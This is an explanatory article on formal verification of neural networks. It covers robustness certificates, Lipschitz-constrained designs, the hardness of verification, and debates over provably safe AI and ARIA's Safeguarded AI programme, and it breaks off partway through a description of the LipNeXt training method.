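# Can neural networks designed for verification keep pace with frontier AI?

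## What it means to verify a neural network, and which designs make it easier

Verifying a neural network means proving mathematically how it behaves on every input in a given set, including inputs it has never been tested on. Testing only samples a network's behaviour, so a model that passes ten thousand tests may still fail the next one. Verification is part of formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of software and hardware.

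A neural network is a stack of layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers, forms weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple activation function. The most common one in verification research is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, often millions of them, so no programmer can explain line by line why the network does what it does. Trained networks can also be brittle. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on ten years of research, recounts how two groups independently found that deliberately chosen changes to an input, too small for a person to notice, can flip a classifier's answer. Researchers call the altered inputs adversarial examples.

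Some researchers try to prove things about networks that were not designed for verification, while others build networks whose behaviour is easier to prove things about. So far, the networks designed for verification have been worse in accuracy, size or training cost, and researchers disagree about whether they always will be. The disagreement matters most for frontier AI, the largest and most capable models at any given time.

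### What a verifier proves

A verifier checks a network against a property that somebody has to write down. The property usually takes the form "for every input in one set, the output lies in another set" (Manino, 2026, *Neural Network Verification for Certified Private Inference*). The classic example is *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which verified 45 small networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for drones. Each network takes in the speed and course of the drone and of a nearby aircraft and scores five possible advisories, and the system picks the one with the lowest score. One of the properties is roughly that if the other aircraft is at least 55,948 feet away and much slower than the drone, the score for "clear of conflict" never exceeds 1,500.

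Most of what people want from a network is hard to verify because it is hard to define mathematically. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives the example of a classifier that should recognise dogs. Proving it correct would require a mathematical definition of which pictures show a dog, and anyone who had one would hardly need the network. Researchers therefore verify properties they can define, above all robustness, which means that small changes to an image should not change its label. Robustness is a much weaker claim than correctness. As Brau and colleagues stress, if a model has confidently mislabelled an image, a proof of robustness for that image shows only that the model is also wrong on all the nearby images the proof covers.

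Text is harder still, because words have no obvious notion of a small change. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from the field's annual competition that works around this. Its proposers paraphrase a sentence many times, use a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers, and draw the smallest box that contains all the lists. The verifier must show that a small classifier gives every point in the box the same label. The proof covers only the classifier, which has about 4,000 parameters, and not the language model that produced the numbers. A paraphrase that the proposers didn't include may also fall outside the box.

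Verifiers differ in what they guarantee. A sound verifier never declares a property proven when it is false. Because soundness matters so much, the competition gives 10 points for a right answer and deducts 150 for a wrong one. Given enough time, a complete verifier also either proves the property or finds a counterexample, an input that breaks it. An incomplete verifier may answer "unknown", which can mean that the network is unsafe or only that the method was too crude to find a proof. Even a complete verifier may not reach an answer in practice, because users stop it after some number of seconds or hours.

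A proof may also fail to hold for the network as it runs on a computer, because many verification algorithms reason about exact real numbers, whereas computers round. An input very close to the boundary can therefore count as a violation on one machine and not on another, and Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 organisers had to rewrite their rules on counterexamples for this reason.

### Radii, norms and two kinds of accuracy

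A robustness proof must specify how large a change to the input it covers. A norm measures the size of the change, and the perturbation radius is the largest size allowed. The two most common norms are the Euclidean norm, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, and the maximum norm, which is the largest single change. Under a maximum-norm radius of 2/255, every colour value in an image may change at once, each by up to two of its 255 brightness steps.

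Radii in different norms are not directly comparable. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers, each between 0 and 1. Changing every number by 2/255 moves the image a Euclidean distance of about 0.43. A Euclidean radius of that size also allows a single number to change by 0.43, which a maximum-norm limit of 2/255 forbids.

A certificate is a proven radius around one input within which a classifier's prediction cannot change. Researchers report a classifier's clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images it labels correctly, and its certified accuracy, the share it both labels correctly and has a certificate for at the stated radius.

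The competition report lists clean and certified accuracy for networks that Konstantin Kaulen of RWTH Aachen University trained with certification in mind. On CIFAR-10 at a radius of 2/255, one convolutional network, a type common in image recognition, reaches 83.54% clean and 66.04% certified accuracy. At 8/255, the same architecture reaches 57.19% and 35.49%. Because both figures fall as the radius grows, a certified accuracy is meaningless without its radius.

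Certified accuracy also depends on the verifier. When Kaulen widened the first network, its clean accuracy rose to 85.37% but its certified accuracy fell to 60.28%. The wider network may still be more robust, because the verifier, which had 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 images, ran out of time on 14.33% of them for the wide network and 6.58% for the narrow one. If all the unsettled images turned out to be stable, the wide network would lead, at about 74.6% against 72.6%. The true figures are unknown, and people relying on a network can't use a guarantee that no one can compute.

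### Why exact answers are expensive

The difficulty arises even with a single neuron. Suppose it has two inputs, each equal to 0.5 plus or minus 0.1, and weights of 1 and −1, so that it subtracts the second input from the first. The result can range from 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2 to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. The ReLU is called unstable because it passes the result through for some of these inputs and returns zero for others. If the weights were both 1, the result would range from 0.8 to 1.2, so the ReLU would always pass it through and the verifier could treat the neuron as plain addition.

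Repeating this calculation layer by layer is called bound propagation. It is fast and sound, but its bounds are loose. For example, suppose a second neuron subtracts the same inputs in the opposite order, and the next layer adds the two ReLU outputs. Each output lies between 0 and 0.2, so the interval calculation puts the sum between 0 and 0.4. The true sum never exceeds 0.2, because at most one of the neurons is active at a time. A verifier using these intervals therefore cannot prove that the sum stays below 0.3, even though it does.

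Splitting the inputs into two cases fixes this. When the first number is at least as large as the second, the second neuron is off and the first is a plain subtraction, so the bound of 0.2 follows directly. The remaining inputs work the same way, and together the two cases give an exact answer.

Twenty unstable ReLUs can produce 2²⁰ cases, or about a million, because each can be on or off. Each of the collision-avoidance networks has 300 ReLUs, and if all of them were unstable there would be around 10⁹⁰ cases. Good verifiers avoid most of this work by discarding whole groups of cases that a quick bound settles. The winner of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN, alternates between bounding and splitting on a graphics processor. Whether it finishes still depends heavily on how many neurons remain unstable.

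Katz and colleagues showed that the difficulty isn't specific to one algorithm. They proved that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that meets a given set of conditions, as a search for a counterexample must do, is NP-complete. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution can be checked quickly. NP-complete problems are the hardest in that class, because a method that solved any one of them quickly in every case could be used to solve every problem in NP quickly, and nobody has found such a method.

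The proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a question about a network. The puzzle consists of clauses such as "A or B or not C", and asks whether some choice of true and false satisfies every clause. The construction goes as follows:

- Give the network one input per variable, 1 for true and 0 for false. To express "not x", compute 1 − x.
- For each clause with entries a, b and c, compute 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − c). The result is 1 if at least one entry is 1, and 0 if all three are 0.
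- Add up the results and ask whether the total can equal the number of clauses.

A "yes" is a solution to the puzzle. A verifier that answered every such question quickly would therefore crack 3-SAT quickly too.

The original proof, by Katz and colleagues, had a gap. Network inputs can take any value between 0 and 1, so the construction needs a device that excludes the values in between, but theirs excludes none of them. *Reachability In Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) replaces it with ReLU(½ − x) + ReLU(x − ½) − ½, which equals zero only when x is 0 or 1. The paper also repairs the other half of the argument, and the result still holds.

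The difficulty of verification comes from the ReLUs. Once we fix which ReLUs are on and which are off, the remaining problem is linear, and computers can solve it efficiently. If the number of ReLUs stays below a fixed limit, verification takes polynomial time, meaning that the effort grows manageably with the size of the rest of the network. Other simplifications help less. Verification stays NP-hard even for networks with a single hidden layer, and for networks in which no neuron has more than two non-zero inputs.

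Even approximate verification is hard in general. According to *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, no polynomial-time method can guarantee to certify even a constant fraction of the radius that a complete verifier would find, unless every NP problem can be solved in polynomial time.

All of this concerns the worst case. Unless P = NP, no verifier can be both exact and fast on every ReLU network, but a particular trained network may still be easy to verify. Katz and colleagues found that many of the ReLUs in their networks could be ignored during the search. Hardness in the worst case also doesn't prevent anyone from deliberately building networks that are easy to verify.

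### Lipschitz constants and the margin certificate

One way to build such a network lets us verify it using its Lipschitz constant, without counting cases. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest factor by which the function can magnify a change in its input. If the constant is 3, moving the input by 0.1 moves the output by at most 0.3.

For a linear layer, the Lipschitz constant under the Euclidean norm is the spectral norm of its weight matrix, the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. An orthogonal layer preserves the length of every vector, so its constant is exactly 1. The ReLU also has a constant of 1. *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (Luo, McDermott and O'Riordan, 2026) gives a short proof that when one function feeds into another, the constant of the whole is at most the product of the two constants. Multiplying the constants of a network's layers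 therefore gives an upper bound on the constant of the whole network.

If each of twenty layers has a constant of 1, the network's constant is at most 1, but if each has a constant of 1.5, the bound is more than 3,300. The product of the layers' constants is only an upper limit, and often a loose one. For example, if one layer doubles its first input and halves its second, and the next layer does the reverse, each has a constant of 2 and the product is 4. Together, though, the two layers return the original input unchanged, so their combined constant is 1.

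A classifier gives each class a score and picks the highest. If its Lipschitz constant L is known, a certificate follows from a single run of the network:

certified radius = (top score − second score) / (L × √2)

For Euclidean distance, the factor is √2 because the smallest output change that closes the gap between the top two scores lowers the higher one and raises the lower one by equal amounts, so a change of length r can close a gap of √2 times r. For the maximum norm, the factor is 2, with L measured in that norm.

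If the gap is 0.7 and L = 1, the certified radius is 0.49, enough to cover a shift of two brightness steps in every colour value of a CIFAR-10 image. With L = 1,000, the radius is 0.0005, about an eighth of one brightness step in one colour value of one pixel, so the certificate is valid but too small to be useful.

The gap matters only relative to the constant L, so multiplying all scores by ten doesn't help, because L also grows tenfold. For this reason, Brau and colleagues divide certifiable robustness into two tasks: building a network whose constant is known and small, then training it to separate the classes widely within that limit. Networks trained in the ordinary way also have a constant, at least if they contain no attention layers, which are central to language models. But nobody knows its exact value, and the product rule tends to give such a high estimate that the certificates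 shrink to almost nothing.

### Designs that make proof easier

A competition benchmark by Linhan Li and ThanhVu Nguyen of George Mason University shows that a network's design affects how hard it is to verify, even when its function stays the same. Their tool, Relusplitter, rewrites a network for a given property so that stable neurons become unstable. The new network computes exactly the same function, so the property holds or fails as before, but it is harder to verify. Networks designed for verification do the opposite, aiming for fewer unstable neurons.

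Some designs bound the network's sensitivity. In a 1-Lipschitz network, no layer magnifies a change in its input, so the margin formula applies with L = 1 and certification takes almost no computation. Other designs keep the neurons stable. Certified training, for instance, includes proven worst-case bounds in the training loss, which leaves a general-purpose verifier fewer cases to check.

Weight-sparse networks keep most of their weights at zero. Researchers hope that each behaviour then depends on a small circuit, the part of the network that suffices for it, which a person or a program can analyse on its own. Sparsity reduces how much must be analysed, but the theorem about neurons with two inputs shows that it does not by itself make verification easy.

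Modular designs split the system into separate networks with narrow connections between them, so that engineers can check each part against its own specification. Verification tools have lagged behind this approach. One competition benchmark is based on a database design in which a first network decides which of several others should handle a request. The proposers found this switch awkward or impossible for verifiers to process, so they trained a single larger network to replace the whole arrangement.

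Randomized smoothing is a different approach that works with any existing model. It adds random noise to many copies of the input and takes the majority vote of the model's outputs. The certificate holds with high probability, but computing it requires running the model many times.

### What counts as keeping pace

Network size is a misleading measure of how well verification scales. According to Manino's slides, verification scales to models with more than 100 million parameters, and the competition does include an image classifier with 138 million. But the tools may fail on a benchmark that is included, and some of the tasks for that classifier let only a single pixel change. Another benchmark has networks with up to 67 million parameters, but they have just two inputs and an architecture known to permit fast verification. The vision transformers, image models with the same kind of attention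 layers as language models, have 68,000 to 76,000 parameters. Their proposers cut them down to two or three layers because full-sized ones were too hard to verify.

A more useful comparison is between a verifiable network and an ordinary one doing the same job, and there are three common ways to express the difference. The simplest is how much clean accuracy the verifiable network loses when both have the same number of parameters and are trained on the same data. This is easy to measure, but it doesn't show whether a larger verifiable network would catch up.

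The compute multiplier is the factor by which computation must grow before the constrained design matches the ordinary one. More money can cover a multiplier of 10. But if the constrained design's performance levels off below the ordinary one's however large it gets, no finite multiplier exists, and spending more will not close the gap.

Time behind the frontier is the delay between the best ordinary models reaching some level of performance and a verifiable model reaching it. Under simple assumptions, this delay can be calculated from the multiplier. A design with a multiplier of 16 is two years behind if the computation used for the largest models grows fourfold every year, and four years behind if it doubles every year.

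The conversion assumes that the verifiable model's developer has a frontier developer's budget. An academic group with a thousandth of that budget would trail by years even if its design cost nothing extra, so a delay estimated from publication dates can overstate the cost of verifiability.

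## Four views of the cost of verifiable designs

Researchers broadly agree that networks designed for verification have so far trailed ordinary ones, but they disagree about why and what to expect. Some blame immature engineering and think the gap will close. Others think that making a network easy to verify also removes something it needs to be capable. A third group would leave the network's design alone and verify something else, such as the code the network writes. A fourth doubts that today's guarantees are worth any loss of performance, however small. One person can hold several of these views, for instance by expecting the gap to shrink while doubting that the guarantees are worth much.

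### The cost is temporary

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) make the most confident case, in *LipNeXt*, that the performance penalty of verifiable designs is shrinking. They build 1-Lipschitz image classifiers at Carnegie Mellon University, and they accept the usual criticism that earlier networks of this kind often failed to learn even small image collections well, did much worse on ImageNet, a far larger collection, and soon stopped improving as they grew. Most of those networks had no more than 32 million parameters and followed an architecture from 2014.

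Hu and colleagues attribute the plateau to the large amount of extra computation that the usual training methods need to keep weight matrices orthogonal. The matrices have to stay orthogonal, or nearly so, for the bound on the Lipschitz constant to be tight. Their own method suits large networks because these train in small steps. For a small step, a short approximation can replace the heaviest part of the calculation, so each update needs at most five extra matrix multiplications. They used the method to train networks of one to two billion parameters and found that results were still improving with size. They conclude that certification "can benefit from modern scaling trends".

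The field is also small and young. Randomized smoothing dates from 2019. Ordinary networks have had far more money and engineering behind them, so any comparison between the two partly reflects that difference in investment. People who hold this view are in effect predicting that verifiable designs need more compute than ordinary networks, by a multiple that will fall over time.

Improvement with size doesn't yet show that the gap is closing, because ordinary networks also improve as they grow. The constrained networks would have to improve faster. Hu and colleagues do show that changing the engineering moved one plateau that had looked like a limit of the whole approach.

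### The cost is built in

The opposite view is that networks are hard to verify because of the same complexity that makes them capable. The AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott come close to this view in their 2025 article *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability*. They criticize mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain a trained network by working out which neurons and circuits do what. They don't discuss networks trained to be sparse or smooth, but if their reasoning is right, it would also count against any design whose guarantee depends on simplicity.

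They point out that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can keep in mind is about a paragraph long, or less than a kilobyte, which is more than a billion times smaller. If a paragraph could capture what the model does, they argue, developers could probably make the model itself orders of magnitude smaller and would never have needed such a large one. They quote Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could identify a pedestrian in an image, the problem would have been solved "ages ago".

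Their second argument is that a simplified account of a model keeps the common cases and loses the rare ones, where no simple rule gives the right answer. The danger often comes from these rare cases. For example, an account of how a car's vision system handles ordinary traffic might omit a cyclist riding on the wrong side of the road.

They also point to a poor track record. In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind spent months looking for the neurons behind one task in Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. The neurons they found did worse when the format of the task changed slightly. DeepMind later cut back its work on sparse autoencoders, tools that try to break a network's activity into a few recognisable features, after the tools did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent.

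All this evidence comes from ordinary networks, and a supporter of verifiable designs could take it as a reason to build networks differently. The argument about length also concerns explanations for people. A machine can check a very long proof, and a certificate based on a Lipschitz constant doesn't explain the network. A 1-Lipschitz network can have a billion parameters that all matter. So the argument counts more against weight-sparse networks, which appeal because people can read their small circuits. For Lipschitz-bounded networks, a built-in disadvantage would have to come from the limit on sensitivity, because a network that can never react strongly to a small change will fail at tasks that require it to. Some of an ordinary network's complexity also seems unnecessary. Hendrycks and Hiscott themselves note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole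 layers.

One way to reconcile simplicity with capability is to verify only the easy decisions. Brassart and Simon (2025), in *Towards a Partial Coverage of Neural Network Explanations Using Approximation Networks*, put several small networks beside a large one, and the system outputs "yes" if any of the networks does. The small networks are simple enough to convert into decision diagrams, data structures that allow quick and exact answers to logical questions, so someone can verify the part of the system behind their "yes" outputs. If no small network outputs "yes", the large network decides, and the system can flag the case for a person to check. On some benchmarks the small networks covered more than 94% of decisions, although the method so far handles only "yes" answers.

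These benchmarks are small tables of data such as the Titanic passenger list, which has 16 yes-or-no features after conversion. Building the diagram for a network with ten hidden neurons took 0.018 seconds on average with 5 inputs and about 45 minutes with 25, while a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 input values. The small networks can also introduce errors, because the large network can't correct a wrong "yes". In one of the best set-ups on a diabetes dataset, the small networks output "yes" for about 27% of the cases where the answer was "no".

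### Moving the guarantee out of the network

If verifying a network is impractical, one alternative is to verify what it produces. Max Tegmark, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Steve Omohundro of Beneficial AI Research propose this in a manifesto (Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), *Provably safe systems*). Their proposal relies on the fact that a proof may be very hard to find but is easy to check. However intelligent an AI system is, it can't prove a false statement, so people can use its proofs without trusting the system, as long as they trust the checker.

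Their plan relies on proof-carrying code, which is software that comes with a formal proof that it meets a specification. It has three steps:

1. Neural networks discover useful algorithms and knowledge, with no constraints on their design.
2. AI systems rewrite the results as ordinary code and prove that the code meets a specification, which people write with AI assistance.
3. Computer hardware and operating systems refuse to run any code that lacks a valid proof.

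The network does not run in the final product, so it doesn't matter that nobody can verify it. Tegmark and Omohundro call this part of their proposal controversial. They expect that powerful verified systems "will generally not be neural networks", because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. In a later talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark described what he called a toy example. A network had learned to add numbers, an automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and his team used the verification language Dafny to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set.

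People already know how to write a program for addition, but they don't know how to write one for much of what neural networks do. Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge that learned translators and chatbots outperform anything people can program by hand. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), a research agenda, includes this kind of program synthesis among its approaches to guaranteed safety but calls it "a form of capability reduction" if a system can turn only part of its knowledge into verified code. Its example is a physicist who can program a rocket's steering but not how they recognise their own mother. A verified system with the same limit would be unable to do tasks like recognising a face. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in a talk called *Formal Verification is Overrated*, likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but considers it "uncompetitive" as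 a replacement for general AI.

A broader proposal keeps the neural network in use and checks what it does. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, are a group of 17 that includes Tegmark and Omohundro. They call for systems with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- The safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
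- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of failure, showing that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

Ordinary network verification checks how a network's outputs relate to its inputs, as in the collision-avoidance example. Whether an output does harm also depends on what happens next, so Dalrymple and colleagues add a world model.

They grade each component by how much safety it would provide. World models range from none (level 0) through a trained simulator that nobody can inspect (level 1) to models proven to agree with the laws of physics (level 4). Level 5 also has no model, because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Verifiers range from no guarantee (level 0) and improvised tests (level 1) to a proof short enough for a person to read (level 10). A strong guarantee needs a verifier at level 8 or above. A single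 system can mix levels, for example with a rigorous model of its sensors and a looser one of the people around it.

The approach could avoid the loss of accuracy because the verifier may check the network's individual outputs instead of the network. If an output passes, it doesn't matter how developers trained the network or whether anyone understands it. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore expect such systems to stay competitive. One of their examples is translating software from C to Rust. Any large language model can write the translation, and the specification requires the new program to behave like the old one and to lack certain security flaws. The world model needs to cover little more than the permitted inputs and what an attacker can do. Another example, a medical diagnosis system, needs a model of the human body. In both cases, somebody still has to write the world model and the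 specification.

### Dickson's objections and the replies

In a 2024 essay, *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson argued that nobody can formally verify safety against the threats people worry about most. One of his examples is a case where formal verification did help, the spacecraft that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. Its engineers used a verification tool to make sure that bugs in the onboard software would not make it fail, but they proved nothing about the landing itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and in an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave the other 80%.

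Living things are much harder to model. In 2022 researchers simulated 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell, which contained two billion atoms. Dickson argues that predicting exactly whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a body of 36 trillion cells over several years. The simulation would also need a detailed starting state. Google scientists spent years mapping a millionth of a human brain, which produced 1.4 petabytes of data. At the same level of detail, a whole brain would take up about 1.4 million petabytes.

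Dickson doesn't expect AI to remove these obstacles in time. AI is good at finding proofs, but the models and the data are harder, and experts have already put millions of hours into them. More workers at expert human level may not change much, and he thinks superhuman AI would come too late. A correct proof also has to match the actual machine, with no hidden defects or backdoors, and a person using a chatbot over the internet can't check that. Outsiders would need continuous physical inspections, which Dickson doubts AI companies would accept.

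One commenter complained that Dickson attacked a stronger claim than his opponents had made. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesis machines that provably can't make certain pathogens, and checking for particular pathogens does not require a simulated body. The complaint is only partly fair because, as Dickson notes, their paper also proposes to keep the risk of harmful uses of any DNA or RNA sequence below a set bound, which is a far larger task.

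Omohundro replied in the comments on Dickson's essay that engineers don't have to verify arbitrary systems, since they can design systems to be provably safe. He said his own aim was to protect infrastructure such as software, cryptography and hardware from attacks by AI. Another commenter thought this would work for a program's own behaviour but not for its effects on everything else. Programmers can prove that a program has no buffer overflows, a common security flaw. But to prove that it will never send a harmless-looking series of requests that triggers an unknown bug in someone else's database server, they would need a full description of that server and of every other system the program might reach.

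Dalrymple and colleagues had expected the complaint that the world is too complex to model. They answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method rests on assumptions about the world, while their method at least makes its assumptions explicit. They also calculate that if the model is wrong with a probability of at most ε at each step, a system proven safe for n steps is safe in the real world with a probability of at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.1%, the guarantee is about 99% over ten steps but only 37% over a thousand. This is close to Dickson's conclusion that the best we can hope for is guarantees about rough approximations over short periods.

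Their other reply is that an AI system that can reliably carry out dangerous plans must have an accurate model of the world, so accurate models must be possible. That may be true, but the model could be inside a neural network that nobody can inspect, which would put it near the bottom of their scale.

### What became of Safeguarded AI

Britain's publicly funded Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funded the idea through its Safeguarded AI programme, which Dalrymple led. The programme's founding document appeared in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that frontier AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper", a verified framework that controls what the AI may do.

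In November 2025 ARIA announced that it had cancelled the selection of a team to develop specialised AI for the programme, shortly before applications closed. Dalrymple explained in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that frontier models had improved faster than he expected, so many of the skills he wanted to pay for would probably arrive anyway. In May 2026 the new programme director, Nora Ammann, set out a revised plan in *Safeguarded AI*. She wrote that ARIA had redirected the £18 million originally meant for training AI to open-source tools for modelling and proof, and that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity, and runs until the end of 2027. Dalrymple has become a technical adviser, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page. By August 2026 ARIA was reviewing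 new applications quarterly and expected to fund only a few.

These changes support Tegmark and Omohundro's prediction that AI would get much better at writing code and proofs, and Dickson's point that proof was never the main obstacle. Ammann writes that as proofs become plentiful, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to audit carefully. She also lists, among the open problems, how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question. The programme still aims to verify systems that use neural networks, such as a power grid controlled by one, where a direct proof may be out of reach. It proposes training a separate mathematical object, called a neural certificate, that is hard to find but much easier to check.

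### The cost buys the wrong thing

A guarantee against the wrong danger isn't worth having, even if it is easy to get. *Position: Certified Robustness Does Not (Yet) Imply Model Security* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) makes this case against today's robustness certificates. As Brau and colleagues stress, a wrong label can have a certificate too. Cullen and colleagues point out that an image can therefore have a certificate after an attacker has altered it to get the wrong label, so a certificate doesn't show that nobody has tampered with the input.

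They illustrate this with a classifier that ignores its input and always gives the same answer with the same confidence. Every input gets a certificate, but none of the certificates is useful. Researchers can spot such a classifier by measuring certified accuracy, because they know the correct labels of their test images. On CIFAR-10, which has ten equally large classes, the classifier would score 10% at every radius. Once a system is in use, though, nobody has the correct labels, and the operator sees only a prediction and a radius.

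The certificates also cover a narrow range of attacks. Most cover only input changes below a certain size in some norm, which are unlikely to include rotating or shifting an image. They don't cover backdoors planted during training or theft of the model. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates can help attackers, because a certified radius shows them where not to look for adversarial examples. They recommend showing certificates only to people with trusted access to the model. They worry more that a company that believes it has a guarantee may neglect other protections. They warn that today's certificates may amount to "security theater".

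The argument is strongest for a single input in live use. Over many inputs, certificates do guarantee a minimum accuracy. The narrower of Kaulen's networks at a radius of 2/255 had a certified accuracy of 66.04%, so no attacker who stays within that radius can push its accuracy on those test images any lower. Whether that is worth the lost clean accuracy depends on whether real attackers stay within the radius, and they have no reason to. The argument also doesn't apply to every kind of verification. The collision-avoidance properties describe what the system should do in a given situation, so verifying them would be useful even if nobody ever attacked it.

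Cullen and colleagues want researchers to start from particular applications, and the "yet" in their title suggests that certificates could improve. Their view is compatible with that of Hu and colleagues, because certified networks could catch up with ordinary ones and still protect against few of the attacks that happen in practice.

### Where the views part

The performance loss from verifiable designs depends largely on whether constrained networks, such as sparse or Lipschitz-bounded ones, can represent what a task requires. If one can, better training may eventually find it. If none can at any size, the loss on that task is unavoidable. For some tasks, mathematicians can prove which is the case without training a network.

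Researchers would have to train constrained and ordinary networks over a range of sizes to find out whether the compute multiplier falls, stays the same or grows with scale. Even if it stays the same, verifiable models would remain a fixed time behind the frontier for as long as computation grows at a steady rate.

Image results may not carry over to language either. Language models depend on attention, which Hu and colleagues left out of their design because its Lipschitz constant is hard to control. Language models may also need to be more sensitive to small input changes than image models. Adding "not" to an instruction should reverse what a model does, while few small changes to a photograph should change its label.

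Finally, someone has to bear the cost. A company that adopts an expensive design on its own loses ground to its competitors, whereas a rule that applies to everyone spreads the burden. Tegmark and Omohundro compare their proposal to drug approval, in which the company selling the product has to show that it is safe. Dalrymple and colleagues would put the burden on developers above a certain level of risk or capability. Both approaches would need the kind of agreement that ARIA now considers less likely. Without it, the most capable models may well come from developers that chose not to adopt verifiable designs.

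## Lipschitz-constrained image classifiers and their accuracy gap

Researchers have tested 1-Lipschitz image classifiers on the same pictures at the same radii since 2021, so the results show year by year how much accuracy the constraint takes away. These networks are difficult to train, but running them takes little compute because a single run gives both the answer and its certified radius. *Fast and Flexible Robustness Certificates for Semantic Segmentation* (Massena, Friedrich and colleagues, 2025) reports certificates for networks that label every pixel of a street scene. The certificates take less than 0.1 seconds for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, about 600 times faster than randomized smoothing.

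Dividing a layer's weight matrix by its spectral norm keeps the layer's Lipschitz constant at 1, but it also shrinks every direction that the matrix stretched less than the maximum. If a layer keeps one direction at full length and halves another, twenty such layers shrink the halved direction to about a millionth, and the network can no longer use the information it carried. Gradients shrink in the same way as they pass back through the layers during training. Researchers therefore aim for orthogonal layers, which keep every direction at full length. But training changes the weights in many small steps, and almost any small change to an orthogonal matrix makes it no longer orthogonal.

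### Three ways to hold a layer at constant 1

Parseval networks, which Cisse and colleagues introduced in 2017, add a penalty to the training loss that is proportional to ‖WᵀW − I‖² for each weight matrix W, where I is the identity matrix. The penalty is zero exactly when W is orthogonal. Brau and colleagues note that a gradient step of the right size on this penalty is also a step of a classical method for making matrices orthogonal. With a single weight of 0.8, one step gives 0.944 and the next gives 0.995. But each training update moves the weights again, and there is time for only a few corrections between updates, so the layers end up approximately orthogonal. If twenty layers each overshoot by 1%, the network's Lipschitz constant can reach 1.22, which invalidates a certificate that assumes a constant of 1.

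**Parameterizations.** Training can instead adjust a free matrix θ, which a fixed formula turns into the weights that the layer uses. The formula returns a permitted matrix whatever θ is. Several formulas do this:

- The matrix exponential starts from A = θ − θᵀ, which is skew-symmetric, meaning that swapping its rows and columns flips every sign. The sum I + A + A²/2 + A³/6 + … is then always orthogonal. For a θ with rows (5, 0) and (1, 3), A has rows (0, −1) and (1, 0), and the result is a rotation by 1 radian, or about 57 degrees.
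- The Cayley transform computes (I − A)(I + A)⁻¹ from the same A. In the example it gives a quarter turn.
- AOL, short for almost-orthogonal Lipschitz layers, only rescales. Prach and Lampert (2022), in *Almost-Orthogonal Layers for Efficient General-Purpose Lipschitz Networks*, divide each column of θ by a number that depends on how much the column overlaps with all the columns, including itself. If θ has rows (1, 1) and (0, 1), the divisors are √2 and √3. The largest stretch falls from 1.62 to exactly 1, but the smallest falls from 0.62 to 0.41, so the layer is safe without being orthogonal. In practice training pushes such layers towards orthogonality.
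- SLL layers (2023) include the activation function and compute x − 2θD⁻¹ReLU(θᵀx + b), where D contains divisors like those in AOL. With one input, θ = 1 and b = 0, this is −|x|, whose slope is always 1 or −1.
- Block reflectors compute I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ from a tall, narrow matrix V. The result flips the part of a vector that lies along V's columns and leaves the rest alone. If V is the single column (1, 1), the layer turns (3, 1) into (−1, −3), which has the same length.

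Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, built their network BRONet on the last of these. One block reflector can't produce every orthogonal matrix. Applying it twice always returns the original vector, so it can't produce the 57-degree rotation above, for instance. But the team found that deep networks of these layers did about as well as networks with more general ones, and the narrow V saves time and memory.

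Convolutions, the layers that slide a small filter across an image, need extra work because an orthogonal filter doesn't make the whole operation orthogonal. A Fourier transform splits a convolution into a separate matrix multiplication for each frequency, and the formula can then be applied to each matrix. Networks that do this have to compute two transforms per layer and do arithmetic with complex numbers.

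Some formulas also rely on approximations, which can break the guarantee. Software has to cut off the infinite sum in the matrix exponential, and Lai and colleagues cite earlier work showing that the resulting layers may have a Lipschitz constant above 1. They also tested LOT, a 2022 method that finds an orthogonal matrix by repeated approximation. It could fail even at 64-bit precision, and one popular way of choosing the starting weights produced a layer that wasn't orthogonal.

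**Staying on the orthogonal set.** The remaining option, used by LipNeXt, is to start with orthogonal matrices and change the training updates so that the weights stay orthogonal. The forward pass is then ordinary matrix multiplication, with no formula for making the weights orthogonal.

### How LipNeXt works

An ordinary update subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights. Hu and colleagues replace this with three steps:

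1. They remove the part of the gradient that points away from the set of orthogonal matrices.
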